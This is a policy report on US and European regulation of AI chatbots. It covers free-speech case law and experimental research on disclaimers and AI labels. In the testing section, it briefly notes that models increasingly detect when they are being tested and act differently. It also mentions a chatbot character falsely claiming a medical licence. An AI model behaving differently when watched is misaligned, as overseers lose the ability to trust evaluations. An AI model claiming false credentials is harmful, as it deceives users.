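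The FRONTIER Act's sponsors prefer licensed private verifiers. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, defends that choice, arguing that the necessary tests don't exist yet and a paid profession would develop them faster. Independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research currently depend on whatever access they can negotiate with the companies. Under the July text, a verifier would have to submit its methods for approval and would lose its licence if they became obsolete. That condition is sensible, but companies may still choose lenient verifiers, as borrowers did with credit rating agencies before 2008. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House, without waiting for Congress, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

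Thresholds go out of date quickly, whoever sets them. In April 2026 a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. By December two models had beaten its hardest test network on every attempt, so that network can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous. If Congress had passed a law in April covering models that can defeat the hardest available test network, with an 18-month delay, models would have met the threshold almost a year before the law took effect.

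A failed attempt is also weaker evidence than a successful one. Astra's success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions, while GPT-5.6 Sol's failure might mean only that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. A rule that restricts models after they pass therefore has stronger evidence behind it than a rule that declares models safe after they fail. The main weakness of testing is that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests can differ from their behaviour in use.

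## How US free-speech law limits each kind of rule

American legislators can't freely choose whether to regulate an AI system's claims, conduct or abilities, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that restrict speech. A state law that forbids a chatbot to tell someone how much ibuprofen to take regulates words, whereas a drug ban or an order to replace a car's faulty brakes regulates a physical thing. The company behind the chatbot can therefore ask a court to strike the law down on free-speech grounds, and the result depends largely on which test the court applies.

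### The tests

False or misleading advertising has no First Amendment protection, so a free-speech defence would have done little to protect DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" slogan. Truthful advertising gets intermediate protection. Under *Central Hudson*, a 1980 Supreme Court case about an electricity company's advertisements, a state must show that a restriction directly serves a substantial interest and limits no more speech than necessary.

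Courts often review compelled disclosures in advertising more leniently, under a test from *Zauderer* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose that they might. A state may require factual, uncontroversial information about a service if the requirement reasonably serves its interest in preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

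Outside advertising, a law that depends on what somebody says usually faces strict scrutiny. The state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Courts are even harsher on laws that favour one opinion over another. A law aimed at conduct can affect speech incidentally without facing this test. For example, a ban on outdoor fires applies to someone burning a flag in protest because it covers all outdoor fires.

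Courts have applied these tests to few AI rules, so most of the following matches are inferences:

| Rule | Example | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on false advertising | FTC order against DoNotPay | None, because the claims have no protection |
| Limit on truthful advertising | Nevada's ban, applied to a chatbot that treats depression well in trials | Intermediate |
| Required factual notice | Maine's notice that a chatbot is a machine | Lighter review under *Zauderer* |
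| Ban on individual advice | New York's original S7263 | Disputed |
| Ban on one side of a debate | A ban on chatbots defending a disputed treatment, but not on criticising it | Strict |

Rules triggered by computing power or test results mostly regulate how companies build and check models, so they raise fewer speech problems. Where these rules require companies to publish information, they are more open to a free-speech challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and disinformation. SB 53's safety frameworks cover engineering and catastrophic risk, so requiring them should be easier to defend than requiring reports on such contested categories.

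### NIFLA v. Becerra

The Supreme Court showed in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) that requiring even a true disclaimer can violate the First Amendment. California had required two notices from pregnancy centres, most of which opposed abortion. Licensed clinics had to tell patients about state-funded services that included abortion. Unlicensed centres had to say, on site and in their advertisements, that they had no licensed medical provider. The Court held 5–4 that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment.

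The ruling on the second notice is a close precedent for AI disclaimers, because the centres had to disclose only that nobody there held a medical licence. The notice failed even under the lighter test. California had not shown that clients were confused about whether staff were licensed, and a billboard with a two-word slogan would have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages.

A state defending an AI notice would want evidence of confusion and a short notice. Pennsylvania's transcript of "Emilie" claiming to hold a licence there is the kind of evidence California lacked. A company could plausibly argue that S7263's large-type notice is unduly burdensome.

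In the same case California argued that "professional speech" was a separate category with less protection. The Court refused to recognise one.

### Chiles v. Salazar

In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado. A 2019 state law barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Violators risked a fine, probation or the loss of their licence. Chiles used only talk therapy and did not challenge the ban on physical methods. The lower courts had treated her therapy as professional conduct that happened to involve speech, so they asked only whether the law had a rational basis.

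Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority on 31 March, rejected that approach. Chiles only spoke, and calling her speech "treatment" did not turn it into conduct. The law also took sides, because it let her help a client accept being gay but not help one who wanted to change. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a much stricter test, rather than striking the law down itself.

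Colorado had argued that states have always policed bad care, including care that consists of words. Gorsuch considered its three examples separately:

- Licensing laws traditionally set the qualifications a professional needs, which doesn't give the state a right to dictate the professional's opinions. He added that the first state bill to license counsellors apparently dated only from 1976.
- Informed-consent laws make a doctor describe the risks of a procedure, but that speech accompanies a physical act that would be an assault without consent.
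- Malpractice law requires a patient to prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. This leaves speakers more room than a law that punishes them for expressing a view.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote separately that a law restricting what counsellors discuss without favouring a side would pose "a different and more difficult question". She pointed out that medical care usually involves speech, so rules about care will often mention what people say, and many such rules carry little risk of censorship.

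Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. She argued that Colorado was regulating a medical treatment and restricted speech only because the treatment consists of speech. In her view, standards of care have to take sides, as when a state rightly stops a dietician from telling an anorexic patient to eat less. She warned that the ruling might make treatments delivered through speech "effectively unregulatable".

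### Two readings for AI advice

The opinion doesn't mention chatbots, so its implications for them have to be inferred. On a narrow reading, it doesn't affect ordinary laws on professional practice. The health law centre CHLPI (2026) notes that the Court distinguished Colorado's law from licensing, malpractice and informed-consent rules, but warns that these distinctions "are not so simple in practice". Illinois's AI therapy law mainly regulates who conducts the therapy, not which views they express, so it looks like a traditional rule about qualifications.

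On a broad reading of *Chiles*, the same law may well be struck down. Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the decision "dramatically shrinks" the power of governments and professions to limit what professionals say. A therapy chatbot only produces words, so Illinois could not point to a physical act that those words accompany. It also couldn't rely on a long history of licensing counsellors. A state restricting medical diagnosis by AI would have a better historical argument, since Jackson traces American medical licensing to 1639.

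Colorado also made a concession that is awkward for states. It accepted that life coaches and others without a licence could lawfully give the advice it forbade Chiles to give. A chatbot company is in the same position as a life coach, and practice laws such as Illinois's target these unlicensed providers.

The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail for laws that only set qualifications. Gorsuch called the question before the Court "a narrow one", and the broad reading would threaten licensing in every profession that works mainly through words. But only three justices (Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson) have signalled they might apply a less strict test to neutral restrictions on health advice.

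The ruling may also push states towards conduct-based rules that are too broad. A precise rule for the man on warfarin would forbid "take 400 mg" and allow "don't take ibuprofen". A company could argue that this favours one view of the right treatment. A court would very probably still uphold the rule, since preventing fatal bleeding is a compelling interest and the rule is narrow, but the state might have to prove its case for every such rule. A ban on all individual advice about medicines favours neither view, so it might face an easier test, even though it would also forbid the warning that could save him.

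Lawsuits by injured users look safer than either, because they resemble malpractice claims. New York's original S7263 only partly resembled one, because it required actual damages but not proof that the advice was careless.

Courts may also treat laws that cover only minors differently. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, argues that it should have mattered more that Colorado's law covered only minors, because states have more power to limit what children hear. If later courts agree, New York's new chatbot law for minors will be easier to defend. But in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, so limiting a law to minors doesn't guarantee that courts will uphold it.

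### Upsolve and legal advice by non-lawyers

The most useful ruling on practice laws so far concerns human volunteers. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train non-lawyers to give New Yorkers sued by debt collectors free, individual advice on filling in a simple state form. Both sides agreed that this would break New York's ban on practising law without a licence. In 2022 a federal judge applied strict scrutiny and stopped the state from enforcing the ban against the volunteers.

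The Second Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for New York, overturned that order in September. It agreed that the ban restricted the volunteers' speech, but held that the ban was content-neutral. Judge Richard Sullivan reasoned that the ban covers anyone who practises law, whatever the branch of law or the message, and applies equally to people who advise creditors or debtors (quoted in Law360's *2nd Circ. Allows NY AG To Curb Nonprofit's Debtor Coaching*). The lower court therefore had to use intermediate scrutiny.

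The volunteers lost again in March, in a ruling that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reproduces in part. On 30 March, the day before *Chiles*, the Supreme Court declined to review the Second Circuit's decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026). Declining review does not decide who was right. Upsolve has appealed again, and the Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, which supports Upsolve, identifies the main question as whether New York needs evidence that the advice harms anyone.

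If the same test applied to chatbots, New York could probably restrict individual legal advice more easily than *Chiles* alone would suggest. The ban is hard to call wholly content-neutral, since someone has to read a chatbot's answer to know whether it is legal advice. But the ban doesn't favour a viewpoint, and Kagan thought that distinction could be decisive. The ruling doesn't bind the federal court in Chicago that is hearing Nippon's case against OpenAI.

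The case also divided advocates for low-income consumers, who usually agree, according to Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law*.

### Whether chatbot output is speech, and whose

All of this assumes that a chatbot's output counts as speech, which courts have not settled. The best-known ruling came in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after using Character.AI. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that stage of the case, that the output was speech. However, she agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive the output, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*.

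A chatbot's developers, users and readers might each have speech rights in its words. Developers train it to answer in certain ways, and users write prompts and, on Character.AI, whole characters. Readers have a right to receive information, whether or not software has rights of its own. EFF, a digital rights group, relies on the rights of all three. In Emilie's case, though, neither the company nor the character's creator seems to have chosen the false licence number, and the investigator's right to receive it is weak.

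Garcia argued that output is speech only if a human intended to express something. She cited an old case about Blackie, a cat whose owners said it could talk. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* recounts that the judges refused to hear a claim that the city had violated Blackie's free speech, since a cat isn't a person. The comparison is an argument against giving rights to the model itself. It doesn't rule out rights for developers or readers, because developers, unlike a cat's owners, train a model on billions of documents to answer questions on subjects such as debt collection.

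The practical worry about leaving AI output unprotected is censorship. FIRE, a free-speech group, warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without free-speech protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over the information AI systems provide. A state could, for instance, forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. This is a strong reason to protect political answers, but it doesn't show that an answer about a drug dose deserves the same protection.

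Courts may protect only some AI output. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a 2024 case about social media that handing decisions to AI might weaken their link to any human's choice. If courts decided that chatbot output is not speech, states could restrict AI advice with little constitutional difficulty. Companies' own advertisements would still be speech, so rules about advertising would not change.

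### The accuracy warning that New York rejected

Claim-based rules have constitutional problems too. On 20 November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required every generative AI system to display a notice that its output "may be inaccurate". The bill was 30 lines long, according to LexBlog (2026), and had passed the legislature almost unanimously. Its two sponsors introduced it after Meta's AI generated false sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including them.

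*NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Hochul called the bill "an inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that might be unconstitutional. She objected that it would cover artistic work that isn't meant to be factual. Netflix, the Motion Picture Association, and trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied her on the bill.

Industry groups also raised practical objections. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked how a voice-only system could "display" anything. The American Fintech Council's *NY AFC Request to Veto Artificial Intelligence Warning Legislation* argued that a warning on every output doesn't tell users when to be careful.

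The constitutional objection is weaker for factual answers, because it is hardly controversial that a chatbot can be wrong, and ChatGPT already displays a warning that says so. The bill's breadth was the bigger weakness, because *Zauderer* concerns commercial speech, and a short story or film script is not advertising. A narrower bill that covered only chatbots answering factual questions would have stood a better chance in court. No court has ruled on the idea; the governor vetoed the bill over fears of what a court might do. Clyde Vanel, the Assembly sponsor, hopes to negotiate a compromise next year.

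Four days later, Hochul signed a five-year ban on toys powered by AI chatbots (Willard and Campbell, 2026, *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*). Banning a toy is a much heavier restriction than requiring one sentence on a screen. The state can present the law as an ordinary product ban, but if its real aim is to restrict what the toys say, a toymaker could cite *Chiles* against it.

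### The pull towards rules on false titles

Legislators who want a law to survive in court have good reason to ban false professional titles. A company that sells health answers under a fake medical licence is close to committing fraud, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. California's AB 489 is therefore probably safe in most of its uses, and the amended S7263 is safer than the original. This legal advantage is a reason to expect more such laws, even if legislators think bad advice is the bigger danger.

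Title rules are harder to defend when they cover fiction or true statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about receiving military medals, so a statement doesn't lose protection just because it is false. New York's ban on chatbots playing fictional humans for minors would be harder to defend than AB 489, since a 15-year-old talking to a Sherlock Holmes chatbot isn't being deceived. Nevada would have similar trouble punishing a company for accurately advertising good trial results.

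European legislators have more freedom to restrict speech than American ones. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but expressly allows restrictions that are necessary to protect health or other people's rights. Courts ask whether a restriction is proportionate, without starting from a strong presumption against every law that restricts speech based on its content. Germany has banned conversion treatment for minors since 2020, including treatment that consists only of talking.

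In 2021, Germany's highest civil court rejected a bar association's suit against the publisher of a program that drafts contracts from a user's answers. The court held that the program didn't provide a legal service as the statute defined it, because it assembled standard clauses, much like a book of forms, and didn't examine anyone's individual case. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that studies a tenant's lease and tells her whether to sue might well need a licence. Its maker would have a much weaker free-speech defence in Germany than in the United States.

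## What disclaimers do to the people who read them

Governor Hochul vetoed New York's accuracy notice because it was too broad and its chances in court were doubtful. Separately, researchers have tested whether several similar warnings make people more careful. Their results mostly support the first half of the boilerplate charge, that disclaimers don't change what readers do. But some warnings work better than others, and a few of the experiments suggest why.

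### Four ways for a disclaimer to fail

A disclaimer changes behaviour only if readers notice it, understand it, believe it applies to the answer they got, and act differently. Suppose the man who takes warfarin asks ChatGPT about ibuprofen and gets the ordinary adult dose, with the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" underneath. He may not see the line, or may see it but not know how to check a dose. He may assume it concerns obscure facts, not a painkiller he has bought for years. Or he may accept that the dose could be wrong and take it anyway, because his knee hurts and the pharmacy is shut.

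Repetition makes the first of these failures more likely. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes brain-imaging research on how people's responses to security warnings fade with repeated exposure. People who learn to ignore warnings in one program may also ignore similar ones elsewhere. Attention recovers after a break, and changing a warning's appearance slows the decline. New York's bill would have put the same sentence on every generative AI system, which would be very likely to teach people to ignore it.

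Most experiments avoid the problem of readers ignoring familiar disclaimers by paying people to read a few short texts, and some researchers also check that participants saw the label. A disclaimer that fails under those conditions will probably fail in ordinary use too, but a success may overstate how well it would work on someone who has already seen it many times.

Researchers also measure different outcomes. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice about what to do. A warning can lower trust without affecting reliance.

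### A thousand answers

Even a disclaimer that changes what people do can leave them worse off. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and users follow 60 percent of both kinds. They follow 540 right answers and 60 wrong ones. A disclaimer then makes them slightly warier of every answer, and they follow 57 percent instead, or 513 right answers and 57 wrong ones. The disclaimer has prevented 3 mistakes, but it has also stopped users from following 27 right answers.

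On these numbers, the disclaimer is worth having only if following a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as ignoring a right one. That is plausible for drug doses and unlikely for recipes. Disclaimers also become harder to justify as chatbots improve. If 99 percent of answers are right, the same general wariness makes users ignore 99 right answers for every mistake it prevents. However, ignoring a right answer can do little harm, as when a user calls a pharmacist, hears the same advice and loses only a few minutes.

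A better disclaimer would help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether a disclaimer does this in an experiment whose design and analysis plan they published before collecting data. They recruited 400 Americans online and gave them two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers randomly assigned good or bad advice. For a quarter of the participants, the advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

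The reminder worked well on the logic questions. Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, the share who switched to wrong advice fell from 56 to 44 percent. The share who switched to correct advice rose from 66 to 71 percent, though that rise could be due to chance. The ratio between the two rates improved significantly. On the jars, the reminder seemed to make people slightly warier of both good and bad advice, but none of the changes was significant when the researchers counted only people who moved at least halfway towards the advice.

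Applying these rates to the 1,000 answers shows how much the difference matters:

| Effect of the disclaimer | Wrong answers followed | Right answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| General wariness (60% to 57%) | 3 fewer | 27 fewer |
| As on the logic questions | 12 fewer | 45 more |
| As on the jars | 8 fewer | 54 fewer |

The last two rows are only illustrations, since each participant answered just two questions of each kind and half of the advice was bad. The contrast between them still makes sense, because someone who rereads a logic question can sometimes find the flaw in the advice, while looking again at a jar of jellybeans doesn't show how many are in the middle. For most people, checking a drug dose is more like counting the jellybeans, unless they ask someone who knows.

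The logic result may also overstate the reminder's effect in everyday use. Participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which Bo and colleagues acknowledge may itself make people think harder. Most people who ask a chatbot a question haven't tried to answer it first. The group that saw the reminder also didn't get significantly more answers right, despite its better pattern of reliance.

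### Warnings that AI can be wrong

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT's actual disclaimer about mistakes and checking important information. In the first experiment, 603 American adults read either an unrelated article or a one-sided article written with ChatGPT that argued for trickle-down economics. Some then saw the disclaimer. Participants rated their agreement with statements like the claim that tax cuts for the rich would benefit everyone, and reported how much they trusted AI-generated content.

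The disclaimer had no significant effect on either measure. For agreement with the article's claims, the data favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by nearly six to one. A longer warning, which explained that AI can reproduce human biases and make things up, lowered trust in AI content in general, but people who had read it were just as influenced by the article as those who hadn't.

A second experiment, with 620 people, added a 77-word correction, which some participants read after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found parts of the article misleading and briefly summarized the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence by about a third of a standard deviation. Combining it with the longer warning worked better still, and the article's remaining influence was too small to detect. The correction alone was not significantly better than the warning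 alone, so the evidence that content matters more than source is only suggestive. Political opinions may also be harder to shift than a decision about a tablet.

Medical advice is closer to the warfarin case. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in children. Ten answers were accurate and five were not. Seven of the 15 carried a disclaimer. Participants rated each answer and said whether they would follow it or seek a second opinion.

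Accuracy mattered far more than anything else the researchers measured. Inaccurate answers scored about two points lower for trust on a seven-point scale. But participants missed some serious errors. One answer listed eye strain or dehydration as the probable cause of a user's headache and disturbed vision, and 36 percent of participants thought it was accurate. Tentative wording also didn't reliably make answers sound less confident. One tentatively worded answer about a rash scored higher for sounding confident than seven of the eight answers written to sound confident.

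The study can't show whether disclaimers work, because the researchers didn't test the same answer with and without one. Among the answers with a disclaimer, participants most often wanted a second opinion (89 percent) on one that told the user to "just ignore" worsening heartburn. Most participants could see that this was bad advice, which may be why they wanted another opinion. About 88 percent also wanted a second opinion on two other inaccurate answers, which had no disclaimer. It therefore seems more likely that participants were reacting to the advice than to the disclaimer. Participants were also only saying what they would do about somebody else's symptoms, and no clinician had checked which answers were accurate.

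*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) suggests that disclaimers can backfire by making AI seem honest. Fifty-two people rated short passages about finance, health and AI, some with a disclaimer in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. A few said in written comments that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, and one said this increased their confidence in the information. The idea is plausible, since people often trust a colleague more after hearing "I'm not sure about this part". But the only evidence for it is these few comments, and the ratings don't show that disclaimers raised trust.

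People's own ratings of how much a disclaimer influenced them are weak evidence of its effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants who saw a bold disclaimer gave an average rating of 3.40, but those who saw no disclaimer still gave 3.12, which means they reported being moderately influenced by a warning that wasn't there.

### Labels that name AI as the source

Many laws require a notice that AI produced a message but no warning about accuracy. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Everyone read a GPT-4o message in favour of a policy that most people have no firm view on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told a third of them that an expert AI model had written it and another third that a human policy expert had. They didn't tell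 the rest who wrote it.

The messages raised support for the policies by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw the AI label, 95 percent believed it, but it made no detectable difference to how much the messages persuaded them. Support rose by 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label, and the margin of error rules out the label having reduced the messages' effect by more than about 2 points. The exception was older participants, whose support rose by about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human label.

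That is strong evidence about these messages, but the label was flattering because it called the model an expert. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the text. A reader who learns that AI wrote an accurate, well-argued case for a policy has little reason to reject it, so the result doesn't show that readers were careless.

Other researchers have found that AI labels lower people's ratings of arguments and advisers. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named AI than when it named a human. In another, people rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. These results may differ from those of Gallegos and colleagues partly because of what was measured. Gallegos and colleagues compared readers' opinions before and after,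 whereas readers who are asked whether an argument is persuasive can mark it down for its source.

For health advice, the source seems to matter a little more. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,502 American adults in July 2025. Participants read advice to fictional patients about cholesterol, chest discomfort and freezing eggs, and were told it came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. For cholesterol and chest discomfort, the advice was either what most people would expect or surprising but correct.

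Participants in these two scenarios rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53 on a five-point scale, ChatGPT's at 3.21, and the AI nurse's at 3.13. The gap was smaller when they rated whether the patient should take the advice, with the nurse at 3.36 on a four-point scale and each AI at about 3.2.

Since the advice on both topics was sound, this lost trust corresponds to the 27 good answers in the example. The experiment included no bad advice, so it can't show whether the AI label would have protected anyone. The label also didn't make participants distinguish more sharply between expected and surprising advice. They rated surprising advice lower whatever its source, and the drop was largest in the chest pain scenario. Distrusting surprising advice is reasonable for someone without medical training, but it can lead them to reject correct advice. For example, being told not to take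 the ordinary dose of ibuprofen would surprise anyone who thinks of it as a harmless painkiller.

The results also bear on title laws such as California's AB 489. When people knew they were dealing with AI, they found a system called a nurse no more credible than ChatGPT. Believing that a human nurse was answering made a larger difference. This gives more support to banning chatbots from implying that a licensed human is present than to banning every use of a medical title. However, people who were sceptical of doctors tended to rate the AI nurse, but not ChatGPT, as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18).

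Source labels probably have smaller effects than these in ordinary use. Landrum and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't correctly say where the advice came from, so their figures describe only people who had taken in the label.

### Reminders to lonely users

A notice that a companion chatbot isn't human is meant to keep people from becoming too attached to it. New York's 2025 law requires one at least every three hours. Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that such reminders may not work and could do harm.

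Their case that reminders may not work is the stronger part. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises it. Several studies bear out Fraser and colleagues' point that people can know a chatbot isn't human and still become attached to it. A reminder can't correct a mistake that the user isn't making. (It could still help someone who really has been fooled, such as a person who believes Emilie's claim to be a psychiatrist.)

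They also suggest that a reminder could deepen an attachment. People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding in someone tends to bring people closer. Other research gives some support to each step, but this doesn't establish that repeating "I am not human" makes people confide more. Someone who has known for months that the chatbot isn't human may not react to the reminder at all.

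The most serious concern is that disclaimers could distress people. In *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo describes research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people feel supported by a chatbot and sad that it isn't human. She argues that a reminder could worsen the isolation of someone with nobody else to talk to and, in extreme cases, encourage suicidal thoughts about joining the chatbot in its own reality. A young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message.

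Interviews suggest that this sadness is real. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a user describes feeling sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". But nothing in the remark suggests that a notice caused the feeling, which seems to be as much about having nobody to talk to as about the software. The final message can't show what a reminder would have done either. It shows only that a vulnerable person can know a chatbot isn't human and have a dangerous wish at the same time.

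None of this evidence comes from a trial of the reminders. A researcher could run one by showing some companion users the New York notice every three hours, showing others nothing, and tracking loneliness, hours of use and distress, with help available for anyone in crisis. Until somebody does, it is reasonable to worry that reminders cause harm, and any benefit is a guess. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would keep reminders but want researchers to find out when a chatbot should send them and when it should hold them back. A fixed three-hour timer can't adjust for this.

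### Supplements, mutual funds and conflicted advisers

Governments relied on disclaimers long before chatbots existed. Since 1994, American makers of dietary supplements have been able to claim without FDA approval that a product supports, for example, a healthy heart, if the label adds that the FDA has not evaluated the statement and that the product is not intended to treat or prevent disease. *Mandatory Disclaimers on Dietary Supplements Do Not Reliably Communicate the Intended Issues* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2015) reviews the research on this notice and concludes that it does not reliably convey what it is meant to.

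The supplement notice probably fails partly because readers have to work out what it implies. A shopper has to know that the FDA does evaluate such claims for medicines, and infer that nobody independent may have checked this one. "This is not medical advice" has the same weakness. It describes the answer's legal status, but the reader needs to know whether the answer might be wrong.

Mutual fund advertisements carry a warning that past performance does not guarantee future results. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010) tested it in *Worthless Warnings?* by showing people an advertisement for a fund with high past returns, with different versions of the disclaimer. The standard wording that the SEC requires did not make people less willing to invest or lower the returns they expected.

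A stronger version did work. It told investors not to expect the fund's strong performance to continue, because funds that have beaten their rivals generally don't keep doing so. The standard warning says only that high returns aren't certain. Any investor already knows that, and high returns could still be very likely. The stronger warning states a fact that contradicts the impression the advertisement creates. "AI can make mistakes" is like the standard warning, since it is true of every adviser and doesn't say how often the AI is wrong, or about what.

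Disclosure can also change how advisers behave. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. When the experimenters paid advisers for accurate estimates, the advisers suggested about $16 on average. When they paid advisers for high estimates and kept this secret, the average was about $20. When advisers had to disclose the incentive, it rose to about $24. The estimators discounted the advice more after the disclosure, but not by enough, and earned less than if they had not known about the incentive.

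The researchers suggested that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, and that some exaggerated more because they expected people to discount what they said. Their follow-up experiments, published in 2011, again found more biased advice after disclosure. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports that after disclosure people trusted a conflicted adviser less but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. That pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private.

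Later results have been mixed. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found little effect in either direction. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that when advisers could choose to avoid a conflict of interest, more of them did so if they had to disclose it. Disclosure can therefore improve advice by giving advisers a reason to avoid conflicts, but it may make advice worse when they can't avoid them.

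Much of this may not apply to chatbots. Users can ignore a chatbot without embarrassment, so they should feel less social pressure to follow its advice. A warning on a web page probably doesn't cause the model to exaggerate. If disclaimers do make AI advice bolder, they more likely do so by influencing the company's managers, who may feel that a notice has dealt with the risk.

### What makes a warning work

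The warnings with the clearest effect on people's judgements contained information they could use. The stronger mutual fund notice described what usually happens to successful funds, and Spearing and colleagues told readers what was wrong with the article they had just read. The wording that failed in each case would have been equally true of any article or fund. The main exception is the reminder that Bo and colleagues tested, which was generic but appeared beside a puzzle people could check for themselves.

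A warning about a particular answer is harder to produce, because it requires deciding which answers deserve one. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that adds such warnings to ChatGPT and Claude. After each reply, a model, by default from another company, checks for problems such as overconfidence, invented facts or risky medical advice. If it finds one, a coloured label appears under the reply, which users can click for an explanation. Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried the extension for two weeks, with the warnings hidden in the first week and shown in the second.

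Of 45 users, 44 said the tool had made them more aware of potential harms, but their behaviour changed much less. In the first week, when the tool flagged replies without telling users, they challenged a reply, checked a fact or asked for sources after 8.7 percent of flagged replies. With visible warnings, they did so after 10.8 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. They corrected or challenged the chatbot more often but asked it for sources less often. The logs don't record checks made outside the chatbot, such as calling a pharmacist, so they may understate the effect. However, users reported checking important information elsewhere slightly less often while the warnings were on, though this change was not significant either.

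Some users relaxed when no warning appeared, and one felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". This is sensible if the tool rarely misses problems, but in the researchers' own tests its results matched their judgement about whether a conversation had a problem only 75 percent of the time. A second human judge matched them 71 percent of the time, so the task is hard for people too. Flagging only some answers implies that the rest are reliable, which a blanket disclaimer doesn't do.

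False alarms also do harm. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which live fact-checking helped people tell true from false, but mistaken alerts steered them away from accurate information. Elangovan and colleagues' tool flagged 44 percent of replies in the second week. At that rate, people soon stop noticing the warnings, even if each one is worded differently. Users rated 80 percent of the warnings about relying on AI for health or legal matters as helpful, but only 42 percent of those about a chatbot sounding human. Dropping the second kind would probably make people more likely to read the first.

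The timing of a warning matters too. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes another warning tool, whose first version sometimes interrupted people before they had finished reading the reply that the warning was about. Participants also found that a permanent panel competed with the conversation for their attention. The designers settled on one compulsory warning, shown after users had had time to read, with further explanation for those who wanted it. They made these changes in response to complaints, so the redesign doesn't prove that the later warning changes more decisions.

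Giving readers something to check can help, but only if they check it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust even when the sources barely supported the claim. A rule requiring chatbots to link to a source could therefore make a bad answer more convincing. A pharmacist's phone number is less likely to do that, because it gives the answer no extra authority.

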